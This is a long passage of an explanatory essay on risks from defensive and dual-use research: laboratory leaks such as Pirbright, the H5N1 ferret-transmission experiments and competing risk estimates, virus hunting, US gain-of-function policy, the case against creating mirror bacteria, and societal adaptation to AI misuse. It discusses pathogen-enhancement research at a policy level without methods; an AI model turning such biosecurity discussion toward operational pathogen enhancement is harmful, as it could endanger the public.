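The United States responded by greatly expanding biodefence research. By 2010 about 10,600 Americans had approved access to the most tightly regulated germs and toxins, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the attack, this expansion gave more people the kind of access he used.

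In 2007, the Pirbright site in southern England housed a government institute for animal diseases and Merial, a company that made foot-and-mouth vaccine. That August, nearby cattle caught a foot-and-mouth strain that no longer circulated in the wild but that both organisations were using. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from the site's old drains, and that lorries had then carried contaminated soil past the farms. Staff had worried about the pipes for years, but nobody had paid to replace them. The evidence that the virus came from the site is very strong. Nobody established which organisation had released it, although Merial grew far more of it.

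The Pirbright leak infected animals on eight farms, whereas the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, which did not come from a laboratory, reached about 2,000. Other laboratory accidents have also done limited harm. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous germs between 1975 and 2016, including laboratory outbreaks of SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, and calls the total number of deaths modest. These accidents show that defensive research can cause the harm it is meant to prevent, but they do not confirm Joy's stronger claim that it is at least as dangerous as the threat. However, the risk of a rare accident that could kill millions is hard to judge from a record of small ones.

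### Making bird flu more transmissible

People who fear such an accident worry mainly about experiments that make germs spread more easily or cause worse disease. This work is often called "gain-of-function" research, but *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that the term covers any experiment that gives an organism a new property, including engineering bacteria to produce insulin.

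By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reported that they had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the teams wanted to find genetic warning signs that health officials could look for in wild viruses. An American advisory board asked them to delay publication because attackers might use the results to make a weapon. Influenza researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted more than eight months. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. It lifted that restriction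 in 2017 and began reviewing projects case by case.

Defenders claim two main benefits: officials who recognise the warning signs can investigate an outbreak sooner, and governments can choose which bird flu strains to make vaccines against in advance. The experiments also showed that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, which some experts had doubted. Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014), in *Reply to “Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments”*, add that the work need not take money from safer research, because public concern about pandemic flu could attract more funding for both. There is some evidence that officials used the results. Experts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of the mutations in viruses there.

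Critics reply that a warning is useful only if it is reliable. A mutation can make one virus more dangerous and have no effect in another. The influenza virus that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs, and Fouchier's own laboratory found that adding it made no detectable difference. Nobody has identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began, so nobody can check whether the warnings improve predictions.

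The critics also think that safer methods would achieve more. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) applies the Nuremberg Code's rule for medical experiments, which lets researchers risk human lives only for benefits that are large enough and that they cannot get more safely. Researchers could instead study single virus proteins, which cannot infect anyone, compare viruses that already exist, or develop vaccines that work against many strains. Companies can now design an mRNA vaccine within days of seeing a genome, so governments also have less need to guess the right strain in advance.

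This reply is strong on surveillance and vaccine choice, but weaker on the basic scientific question of whether H5N1 can spread through the air between mammals. Only an experiment with a whole virus could prove that it can. The value of this proof is doubtful, since some governments were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby try to quantify the danger of such research by multiplying the chance of an accidental pandemic by the number of people it would kill. They calculate this for one laboratory working for one year at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment.

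| Input | Low | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker catches the germ | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4 infections in 2,044 American laboratory-years |
| Chance that the infection then spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% | Models of outbreaks |
| Share of humanity that catches it | 24% | 38% | Past flu pandemics |
| World population | 7 billion | 7 billion | |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% | A much weakened virus; H5N1 in people |

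At the low end, the chance of a pandemic is 0.2% × 5%, or one in 10,000 a year, and the pandemic would kill 24% × 7 billion × 1%, or about 17 million people. The expected toll is therefore about 1,700 deaths per laboratory-year. The same steps at the high end give about 1.9 million. The published figures are 2,000 and 1.4 million. (The paper prints the low pandemic toll as 2 million, which seems to be a slip, since only 17 million fits its own inputs and result.)

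These are averages over many possible years. In almost every year nobody would die, and in a very few the toll would be enormous. The high result is more than 1,000 times the low one, mainly because the fatality rate varies by a factor of 60. The chance of worldwide spread varies by a factor of 12.

Lipsitch and Inglesby say the estimate could be too high, because most of these experiments take place in laboratories with extra protection and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It could also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which makes accidents look rarer than they are. Records from one American institute, which counted the hours people worked, suggest about one infection for every 100 years of full-time work. The estimate also leaves out theft and deliberate release.

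### Fouchier's 33 billion years

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier started from the same American data and concluded that his laboratory would cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. That risk is about 40 million times lower than the 2014 estimate. The table breaks the difference into its parts and gives Lipsitch and Inglesby's response to each, from *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

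| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | The critics' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, of which the data contain none | 4 | Nothing shows that virus laboratories have fewer accidents |
| Counts risk per person, with 10 staff instead of the average 34 | 3.4 | Many people with access spend little time inside |
| Sealed cabinets, protective clothing, trained staff working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
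| Vaccinates staff | 2.9 | The original 0.2% already reflects vaccination |
| Gives antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | The original 0.2% already reflects prompt treatment |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | More like 5 to 8, if the drugs and vaccine work |
| Quarantines exposed staff | 100 | No data support the number |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not to people | 2 | This undermines the reason for the experiments |

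The first five adjustments reduce the chance of an infection by a factor of about 2,000. The last three reduce the chance that it spreads by a factor of 20,000, and the two factors of 100 account for most of that. Without those two factors, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 4,000.

Fouchier multiplies these factors as if the safeguards worked independently, but several depend on somebody noticing the accident. Staff cannot take drugs or go into quarantine after an exposure that nobody knows about. The critics cite a simulation in which the chance of missing an infection was roughly 5% to 15%. If that is right, measures that begin only after someone notices an infection can reduce the risk of spread by at most a factor of 7 to 20, however well they work.

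One mistake can also defeat all the safeguards at once. In 2014 the CDC disclosed three incidents in which staff moved dangerous material out of secure laboratories because they thought it was harmless. One involved anthrax, another Ebola virus, and the third a sample containing a dangerous bird flu virus that nobody knew was there. The recipients had no reason to take special precautions. If a similar mistake had even a one-in-a-million chance of starting an outbreak each year, that would mean an outbreak about once in a million years, far more often than once in 33 billion years.

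The critics also make too much of weak data. Their infection rate comes from four cases, none involving a virus. Fouchier is right that a purpose-built laboratory should be safer than average, and nobody has shown that his ferret viruses would kill 60% of the people they infected. But he also cites the lack of recorded infections in a decade of similar flu studies, which is weak evidence of safety. As of 2017, 14 laboratories were modifying bird flu viruses in this way. Even if each had a 0.2% chance of an infection every year, there would be a 76% chance that none of them had one in ten years.

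His argument about ferrets is the least convincing. If the altered viruses are unlikely to spread between people, the experiments are safer, but their results are less useful for predicting human pandemics. In Lipsitch and Inglesby's example, only one ferret virus in four would be dangerous to people, which cuts the risk by three quarters but makes three out of four warnings false.

A wider estimate lies between the two. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, in a study for the US government, put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an American accident in this kind of research at 0.002% to 0.1% and judged deliberate misuse about as serious. The paper doubles this range to include misuse and multiplies it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

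Natural flu pandemics have come about once every 30 years, a yearly chance of roughly 3.3%. If a laboratory pandemic would be as severe as a natural one, the research would have to prevent between 0.5% and 24% of the harm from natural pandemics to offset its own risk. A broad research programme could plausibly prevent 0.5%, but 24% would be very hard to reach, especially for experiments whose main benefit is better warnings.

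### Virus hunting and DEEP VZN

Researchers can also add risk by collecting dangerous viruses that already exist. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme to look for unknown viruses in wild animals. Its researchers planned to collect about 800,000 samples in up to 12 countries and expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses. They would then work out which could infect people, so that others could prepare vaccines and help communities avoid the animals that carried them.

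Critics saw danger at each stage of the programme. Collectors could catch a virus in a remote cave and carry it to a city, or a virus could escape from a laboratory. The biologist Kevin Esvelt worried most that the programme would succeed, because attackers could then pick a virus from a public list of those likely to cause a pandemic. Others doubted that the programme would find the right virus. By one estimate, more than 600,000 unknown animal viruses might be able to infect people, so even 12,000 discoveries would cover less than 2% of them. An earlier USAID programme, PREDICT, had found more than 900 new viruses in about a decade, but not the one that caused COVID-19.

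USAID ended DEEP VZN in 2023, and David Willman reported the decision in the *BMJ* under a headline about safety fears. Supporters of virus hunting can fairly say that people meet infected animals every day, whether or not scientists are watching, and that samples from earlier expeditions helped researchers understand the origins of SARS. But testing people and livestock where new diseases tend to appear can provide much of this benefit. It finds viruses that are already infecting people, without bringing thousands of unknown ones into laboratories.

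### American policy since May 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on what it called "dangerous gain-of-function research". News reports often described it as a ban. Renz, an opponent of the research, points out in *Gain-of-Function Is Back* that the order ended federal funding for such work only in countries of concern, such as China, and in others without adequate oversight. In the United States, it suspended federally funded work until officials had written a new policy, and gave them 120 days to do so. In May and June the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued notices on how it would apply the order.

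The new policy took more than 14 months. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* gives the approval date as 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. It was due to take effect in mid-November 2026.

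Earlier rules relied mainly on a list of pathogens. The new policy covers experiments on any biological agent if they seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving certain results, and could seriously harm society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* says these results include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and weaker protection from vaccines. Institutions must check all their life-science research against these criteria. Projects that might qualify as dangerous can still receive funding after reviews by the institution, the funding agency and an independent body. Violations can lead to a loss of federal funding for up to five years.

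Many scientists object to the breadth of these categories. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that stopping such research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers, Allen Segal, would prefer investment in safer facilities and training. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar fears among infectious disease specialists.

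The objection has force because researchers must study how germs escape a vaccine to tell whether it will keep working, and some of that work could fall under the policy. But a list of germs would cover too little, since it cannot include a virus that nobody has discovered yet. Much will depend on how reviewers interpret "substantial risk", because a broad reading could cause long delays for much ordinary vaccine research, while a narrow one might allow experiments like those on ferrets to continue. Critics disagree about whether the policy is too strict, as the microbiologists argue, or too permissive, as Renz argues.

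The prohibition also applies only to federal funding, although officials plan to consider rules for private research. Sandberg notes that when the United States restricted federal money for embryonic stem cell research, private funders continued, several states paid for the work, and research went on abroad. He also observes that bans influence researchers more than criminals, because most researchers work openly and depend on grants. A funding rule could therefore greatly reduce such work in American universities but do little about a less careful laboratory elsewhere.

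### Where most of the added risk comes from

Defensive research on disease varies greatly in how much danger it adds. The table compares examples by what could escape and what an attacker could learn from them.

| Research | What could escape | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters and far-UVC lamps | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Designing an mRNA vaccine from a genome | Nothing at the design stage | Little |
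| Growing a known virus to make vaccine | A disease that people already know how to fight | Little |
| Collecting unknown animal viruses | A virus that nobody has a test or vaccine for | Which natural viruses are most dangerous |
| Making a virus more transmissible | Possibly a new pandemic | How to make a virus more dangerous |

Contagion makes the biggest difference to how much harm a release does. The 2001 anthrax letters killed only five people, even though somebody sent the spores deliberately, because anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person. The 1977 flu virus spread around the world, though probably nobody intended it to. A small chance of releasing a contagious pathogen can therefore be a greater risk than a much larger chance of releasing a non-contagious one.

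Risk also grows with the number of laboratories and people involved, because any laboratory could have an accident and anyone with access could be careless or malicious. Sealed cabinets protect against carelessness but do little to stop a trusted employee from taking a sample home. Requiring two people to be present helps prevent both carelessness and theft. Regular testing of staff would catch some unnoticed infections, so that treatment and quarantine could begin before the germ spread.

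Some risky research is worthwhile because it has no substitute. Vaccine makers sometimes have to grow live virus, so the right response to the Pirbright leak was to repair the drains and keep making vaccine. The case for the most dangerous experiments is weaker because there are safer ways to prepare for the same pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that funders should compare each experiment with what the same money could achieve elsewhere, rather than with doing nothing.

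Funders also have to decide early whether to support such research. Both teams published their ferret studies in 2012, and nobody can take back the findings. Restraint can prevent more harm before anyone has made the dangerous organism, as with mirror bacteria.

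## The case for not creating mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) considered whether drugs, resistant crops and laboratory safeguards could make the risk acceptable, and concluded that they could not. Joy called for relinquishing whole fields of technology, and this proposal applies the same idea to one kind of organism. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

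### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. This property is called chirality. Living things mostly use only one form of each molecule. They build DNA from right-handed sugars and proteins from left-handed amino acids. Molecules in the body recognise each other largely by shape, so the wrong form often does not work, just as a left glove does not fit a right hand. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose but cannot metabolise it (The Straits Times, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*).

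In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite handedness. Its parts would still fit each other, so on its own it would function like an ordinary bacterium. A mirror bacterium could come only from a laboratory, because evolution works in small steps and producing one from existing life would require reversing all these molecules at once.

Chemists already make single mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. These molecules cannot reproduce, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says they are not a focus of concern. A living mirror cell would be far harder to make. Adamala and colleagues thought it was at least a decade away, and two of them estimate 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimated cost of about half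 a billion dollars.

### Why natural defences might fail

An immune response usually begins when the body recognises molecules that are typical of germs. Mirror versions of those molecules might not fit the body's sensors, so the response might never start. Later steps, such as cutting up a germ's proteins and showing the pieces to other immune cells, also depend on handedness. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead keep multiplying, and could kill by sheer numbers without producing any toxin. Animals and plants also recognise germs by handed molecules, so one kind of mirror bacterium might infect a very wide range of species.

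Outdoors, the main killers of bacteria are viruses called bacteriophages, which could not reproduce inside a mirror cell. Microscopic predators might swallow mirror bacteria but fail to digest them. But mirror bacteria would also find less to eat, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness.

Whether mirror bacteria spread would depend on whether their lower death rate outweighed their slower division. Nobody has been able to measure either rate, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in a pond 100 of every 1,000 ordinary bacteria divide each day and 100 die, so the population is stable. If mirror bacteria divided half as often and died a quarter as often, 50 of every 1,000 would divide each day and 25 would die, and their numbers would double about every four weeks. If they divided only a fifth as often, 20 would divide and 25 would die, and they would slowly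 disappear.

The scientists also released a 299-page technical report. According to its abstract, quoted in the forum post *Technical report on mirror bacteria*, it is "plausible, even likely" that sufficiently robust mirror bacteria could spread unchecked and infect many species. The article in *Science* is more cautious about the worst case. Its authors write only that they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

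### What experiments have shown

Experiments on mirror molecules support parts of this argument. The table draws on Adamala and colleagues and on Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*.

| Claim | Evidence so far | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Immune systems would miss it | Mirror proteins resist being cut up and do not reliably trigger antibodies | That a whole mirror bacterium would get past every layer of immunity |
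| Infections would be severe | Two inherited immune disorders kill 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment | That infected healthy people would be in a similar position |
| It could find food | Ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness | That it would grow fast enough in soil, water or a living body |
| It would last outdoors | Mirror DNA was still detectable in pond water after a year, ordinary DNA for only a day | That a living cell would survive, since drying and heat would harm it as much as any other |

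The greatest uncertainty is how the parts of the immune system would work together against mirror bacteria. Some parts do not depend on handedness. For instance, certain immune cells swallow latex beads, and can attack what they swallow with reactive chemicals that would also damage a mirror cell. Cooper and Sweere explain that the working parts could partly compensate for the failing ones if they operate in parallel, but that one failed step could disable a whole chain if they operate in series.

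Their primer is not an independent check on the 2024 analysis, because Cooper helped write that analysis and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to discuss these risks. But Michael Kay, a biochemist who also helped write the analysis, acknowledges in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there is not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

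### Why the authors ruled out relying on defences

One proposed safeguard is to make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. Adamala and colleagues argue that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that adding more dependencies would reduce the chance of escape without eliminating it. More importantly, somebody could deliberately remove the safeguards or repeat the work without them.

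Medicine might help some people. In a conference talk, *Beyond the immune system*, Wang (2026) suggests that a few existing antibiotics, such as ciprofloxacin, might work because they are not limited to one handedness. But antibiotics normally help the immune system finish clearing an infection. If the immune system hardly responds, even a drug that works well in the laboratory may fail to cure the patient, and the surviving bacteria could evolve resistance. Vaccines might prompt an immune response, but mRNA vaccines, the quickest to design during COVID-19, would not work because the recipient's cells would make proteins of the ordinary handedness.

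Air filters and ultraviolet lamps should work about as well on mirror bacteria as on ordinary ones, because neither depends on the handedness of a microbe's molecules. They could make buildings safer but cannot protect wheat fields or forests.

Protecting ecosystems is much harder than protecting people. Scientists might engineer a few crops to resist mirror bacteria, but not every wild plant and animal. They might also release mirror bacteriophages, but these would decline as the bacteria became scarce, leaving some bacteria to recover. The technical report, as quoted by Hanks in The Debrief, says mirror bacteriophages would have "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm. WHO also thinks countermeasures for all affected species would probably be impossible.

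Defenders may have decades to prepare, which weakens Joy's objection about timing. But they would still have to apply a finished defence across the whole living world and keep applying it. The argument is therefore strongest for ecosystems. It is less certain for people, because some might be able to rely on drugs and protected buildings, though they would still need food.

### Testing a defence without the organism

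*Computational Perspectives on Amoxicillin and Staphylococcus Aureus in Mirror Life* (2025) instead urges scientists to develop effective containment and countermeasures before going further towards mirror life. This resembles differential technology development, but it is hard to know whether the countermeasures are good enough. "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being", according to notes from a British government expert meeting in January 2025, quoted in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. A full test of a treatment would require infecting an animal with mirror bacteria, so defenders would first have to create the bacteria they want to guard against.

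Researchers can avoid some of this problem by testing mirror molecules on ordinary bacteria. To learn whether an antibiotic would kill a mirror bacterium, they can test the antibiotic's mirror image on the ordinary bacterium. The result should be the same, because the chemistry is the same with everything reversed. Wang describes a 2026 study that found mirror forms of several antibiotics largely inactive, which suggests that the ordinary forms would fail against mirror bacteria. Cooper and Sweere propose a similar test for food, in which researchers would try to grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients.

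The method works for a drug or a nutrient but not for a whole immune system, because the equivalent experiment would need a mirror animal. Scientists can still expose animals or cultured tissue to individual mirror molecules. In *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, calls this the next big question to check and says it shouldn't be hard with a laboratory and funding. The centre has drawn up a list of low-risk experiments.

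Adamala and colleagues support this kind of research, as well as work on detection and on countermeasures that might give limited, local protection if prevention fails. They want the countermeasure research to be open and international so that it does not look like preparation for a weapon. None of the work should produce mirror bacteria or their key precursors. They would drop their objection to mirror life if compelling evidence showed that it was not extraordinarily dangerous, but evidence from tests on separate molecules may never be strong enough.

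### Two years of statements and one funding rule

Scientists and officials discussed the warning at meetings in Paris, Manchester, Washington and elsewhere during 2025. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations that September. A statement signed that year at the Spirit of Asilomar biotechnology conference said nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further, recommending a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, calls for a global forum to agree on "red lines".

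Such statements show that the warning reached people who could act on it, but they are not many separate assessments. WHO's document, for example, relies heavily on the 2024 analysis and repeats its estimate of at least a decade.

Funders' decisions have more practical effect, and until recently some funders were paying for work towards mirror life. Ireland reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that aimed to build and safely deploy mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders supported related projects. Several American funders have since refused to pay for attempts to create mirror life. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

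The firmest rule is the July 2026 US policy on high-risk biology. ASPR's text lists creating mirror organisms among the research that the federal government will not fund. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article about the policy, reports that no government had yet passed a law against creating mirror life. Fady told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not immediately adopted a moratorium on work leading directly to mirror life.

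### Disagreement about the danger

Some specialists think the case for catastrophe goes beyond the evidence. At a September 2025 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Others warned of survivorship bias, because biologists judge what can live in the wild from organisms that survived, while the fossil record contains many that did not. Another thought it was too early to choose ways to reduce the risk. These were individual opinions, and the workshop did not seek a consensus.

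Participants also noted that some substances made by cells are harmful in their mirror form, so the ordinary forms found in nature might poison a mirror bacterium. Cooper and Sweere reply that the limited research so far found such effects only at concentrations higher than those in nature, but agree the question needs more study.

These doubts are good reasons for more experiments but do little to justify making the organism. If it has almost no use, even a small chance of irreversible harm is enough reason not to make it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, reach a similar conclusion using a framework they developed for gain-of-function experiments. Their conclusion carries some weight because both had defended the ferret studies of bird flu. They think mirror molecules are worth pursuing, but they judge that the risks of mirror organisms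 currently far outweigh the benefits.

Whether the organism really has so little use therefore matters. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports on symposia in Japan where one speaker argued that mirror life would greatly speed up work on new drugs, long-lasting antibodies and materials such as mirror silk, and presented estimates of its economic value. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* also objects that the discussion has concentrated on the dangers. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis once saw mirror life as a separate industrial biology that natural germs could not infect. That resistance to natural enemies is now the main reason to fear it, and Church co-signed the 2024 warning.

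Adamala and colleagues answer that chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Like a nanofactory, chemical production would provide most of the benefit without creating anything that copies itself. This answer is convincing as long as chemical production is good enough, but it would be weaker if an important mirror drug remained too expensive to make chemically.

### How much useful research a restriction would catch

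A ban on trying to create mirror bacteria would affect almost no current work. The 2024 authors do not believe anyone is still pursuing that goal. Restrictions on the steps leading up to mirror bacteria could affect much more. Adamala and colleagues would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and would consider monitoring purchases of certain ingredients. They want no new restrictions on mirror drugs and want most research on synthetic cells to continue.

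The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build proteins in cells, and a mirror version could produce mirror proteins for medicine more easily than chemists can. It would also remove an important obstacle to mirror life, so some scientists would ban it. Fady is against making one but could accept its use outside cells if nobody ever put it into a living or synthetic cell. That condition would be hard to enforce once many companies had the technology.

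RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which to monitor. Setting a limit earlier would leave more time to react if somebody crossed it, but would also block more useful work. Because of that loss, uncertainty about the danger matters much more in deciding whether to restrict research than in deciding whether to create mirror bacteria.

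### Would restraint last?

Agreeing not to create mirror bacteria was unusually easy. Few laboratories could attempt such expensive and difficult work, and some of the people best able to do it had decided against it. They had at least ten years' warning. No company depended on selling mirror bacteria, and no patients were waiting for a treatment that only the bacteria could provide. Sandberg found that bans can work under similar conditions. The ferret experiments were harder to stop because laboratories already had the viruses and researchers saw immediate uses for the results.

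Each of these conditions could change. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects further progress to lower the cost and complexity of making mirror life, which would let more groups try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each capable group has a 0.1% chance each year of making a mirror bacterium despite the agreement. With five groups, the chance that at least one does so within 20 years is about 10%. With 50 groups it is 63%, even though each group's annual chance is the same.

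AI could also shorten the warning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI may produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, ten years of warning would shrink to one, less than the 14 months American officials took to write their 2026 policy. The paper predicts smaller gains in fields that need slow experiments, so laboratory biology would probably not speed up that much. But a plan that relies on having a decade to respond could fail even if progress were only three or four times faster.

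People might create mirror bacteria for reasons other than money. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of RAND's strategy reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, lists people who reject the warnings, people who think they can control the organism, and people who want a weapon. RAND doubts that governments can wait and adjust, because there may be few reliable signs before somebody succeeds. Participants in a National Academies workshop proposed agreeing in advance on technical milestones at which researchers would stop and review the evidence. This would help with laboratories that publish their work, but not with a secret programme.

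RAND therefore wants the United States to work with China from the beginning, sharing research and risk assessments openly. Restraint among American allies alone would not cover China, which has the scientists to do the work, and Chinese officials might suspect that the others were continuing in secret.

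## Time for society to adapt to advanced AI

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could ask everyone to stop before anybody had made one. It is too late to do the same for many AI abilities, such as writing convincing fraudulent emails or finding software flaws, because companies have already built systems with them. But a new ability usually appears first in a few companies' best systems, months before anyone can download an equally capable system. One proposal is to use those months to prepare.

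### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce harm from AI. Developers and governments can change what AI systems are able to do or who gets to use them, for example by training a system to refuse dangerous requests. Society can also change other things, so that AI systems with the same abilities and the same users do less harm. The paper calls this second approach adaptation, the term used in climate policy for preparing for a warmer world rather than cutting emissions.

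Adaptation can interrupt harm from AI at three points. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords, then sells the stolen designs to a foreign government. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company might keep its employees' names and contact details off the internet. *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff to spot such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. *Remedy* limits the damage after the theft. The company could mix false designs in with the real ones beforehand, and its government could discourage engineers from working for the buyer, who may need their know-how to use the designs.

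As an invented example, suppose such emails cause 100 thefts a year in one country, at $1 million each. AI then triples the number of emails, which raises the yearly loss from $100 million to $300 million. If avoidance cuts the number of emails by 30%, defence halves the share that succeed and remedy reduces the cost of each theft by 40%, the loss falls to $300 million × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = $63 million. This is less than the $100 million lost before AI, even though criminals still have the same AI system.

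The approach also covers harms unrelated to theft. For instance, if AI-generated videos mislead voters, a country can investigate and, in an extreme case, rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done for other reasons.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation partly because restrictions get harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing to train the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Regulators would therefore have to watch more and more small developers. Restricted models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

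As AI changes, people have to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, put them into practice and check whether they worked. Putting a response into practice can be very slow. The paper gives the example of smoking, which societies took decades to act against after the harm was widely understood. They may have only months to act on a risk from AI.

### Toner's adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced computer chips, guarding AI models against theft and building safeguards into them.

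Toner sees some value in all three measures but doubts that they can keep a dangerous ability scarce for long. A government can keep track of the world's most advanced AI systems, because only a few organisations can afford to build them. But a terrorist who wants help attacking a power grid needs only a system that is good enough for the task, and the cost of building one falls quickly. According to Toner, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

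She compares this with a world in which nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough to make one. Inspectors would then have to watch everyone with a large plot of land. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute also accepts that people may misuse AI, but warns against copying nuclear controls. Those controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and governments could enforce them only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

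People can give society more time to adapt by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier or by delaying its wide release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that electricity companies need 12 months to replace vulnerable equipment, and that a freely available model can attack this equipment five months after the first restricted model can. If the companies start work when the restricted model appears, they will be exposed for seven months. If a forecast let them start four months earlier, and the free release were delayed by two months, they would be exposed for one month.

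A buffer period helps only if people use it to prepare. In 2025 Toner thought such a period had already begun for AI that helps novices make known germs, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. She suggested developing a universal flu vaccine, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. That same year, the US government cut mRNA vaccine research.

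### How far behind are open models?

The usual way to estimate the buffer is to compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot take it back or see what they do with it, and they can often remove its safeguards.

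Epoch AI compares general ability using an index that combines many tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks only at skills useful for cyberattacks, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Two newer estimates come from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

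| Estimate | Published | Ability compared | How far behind open models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months on average since 2023 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average in 2026 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

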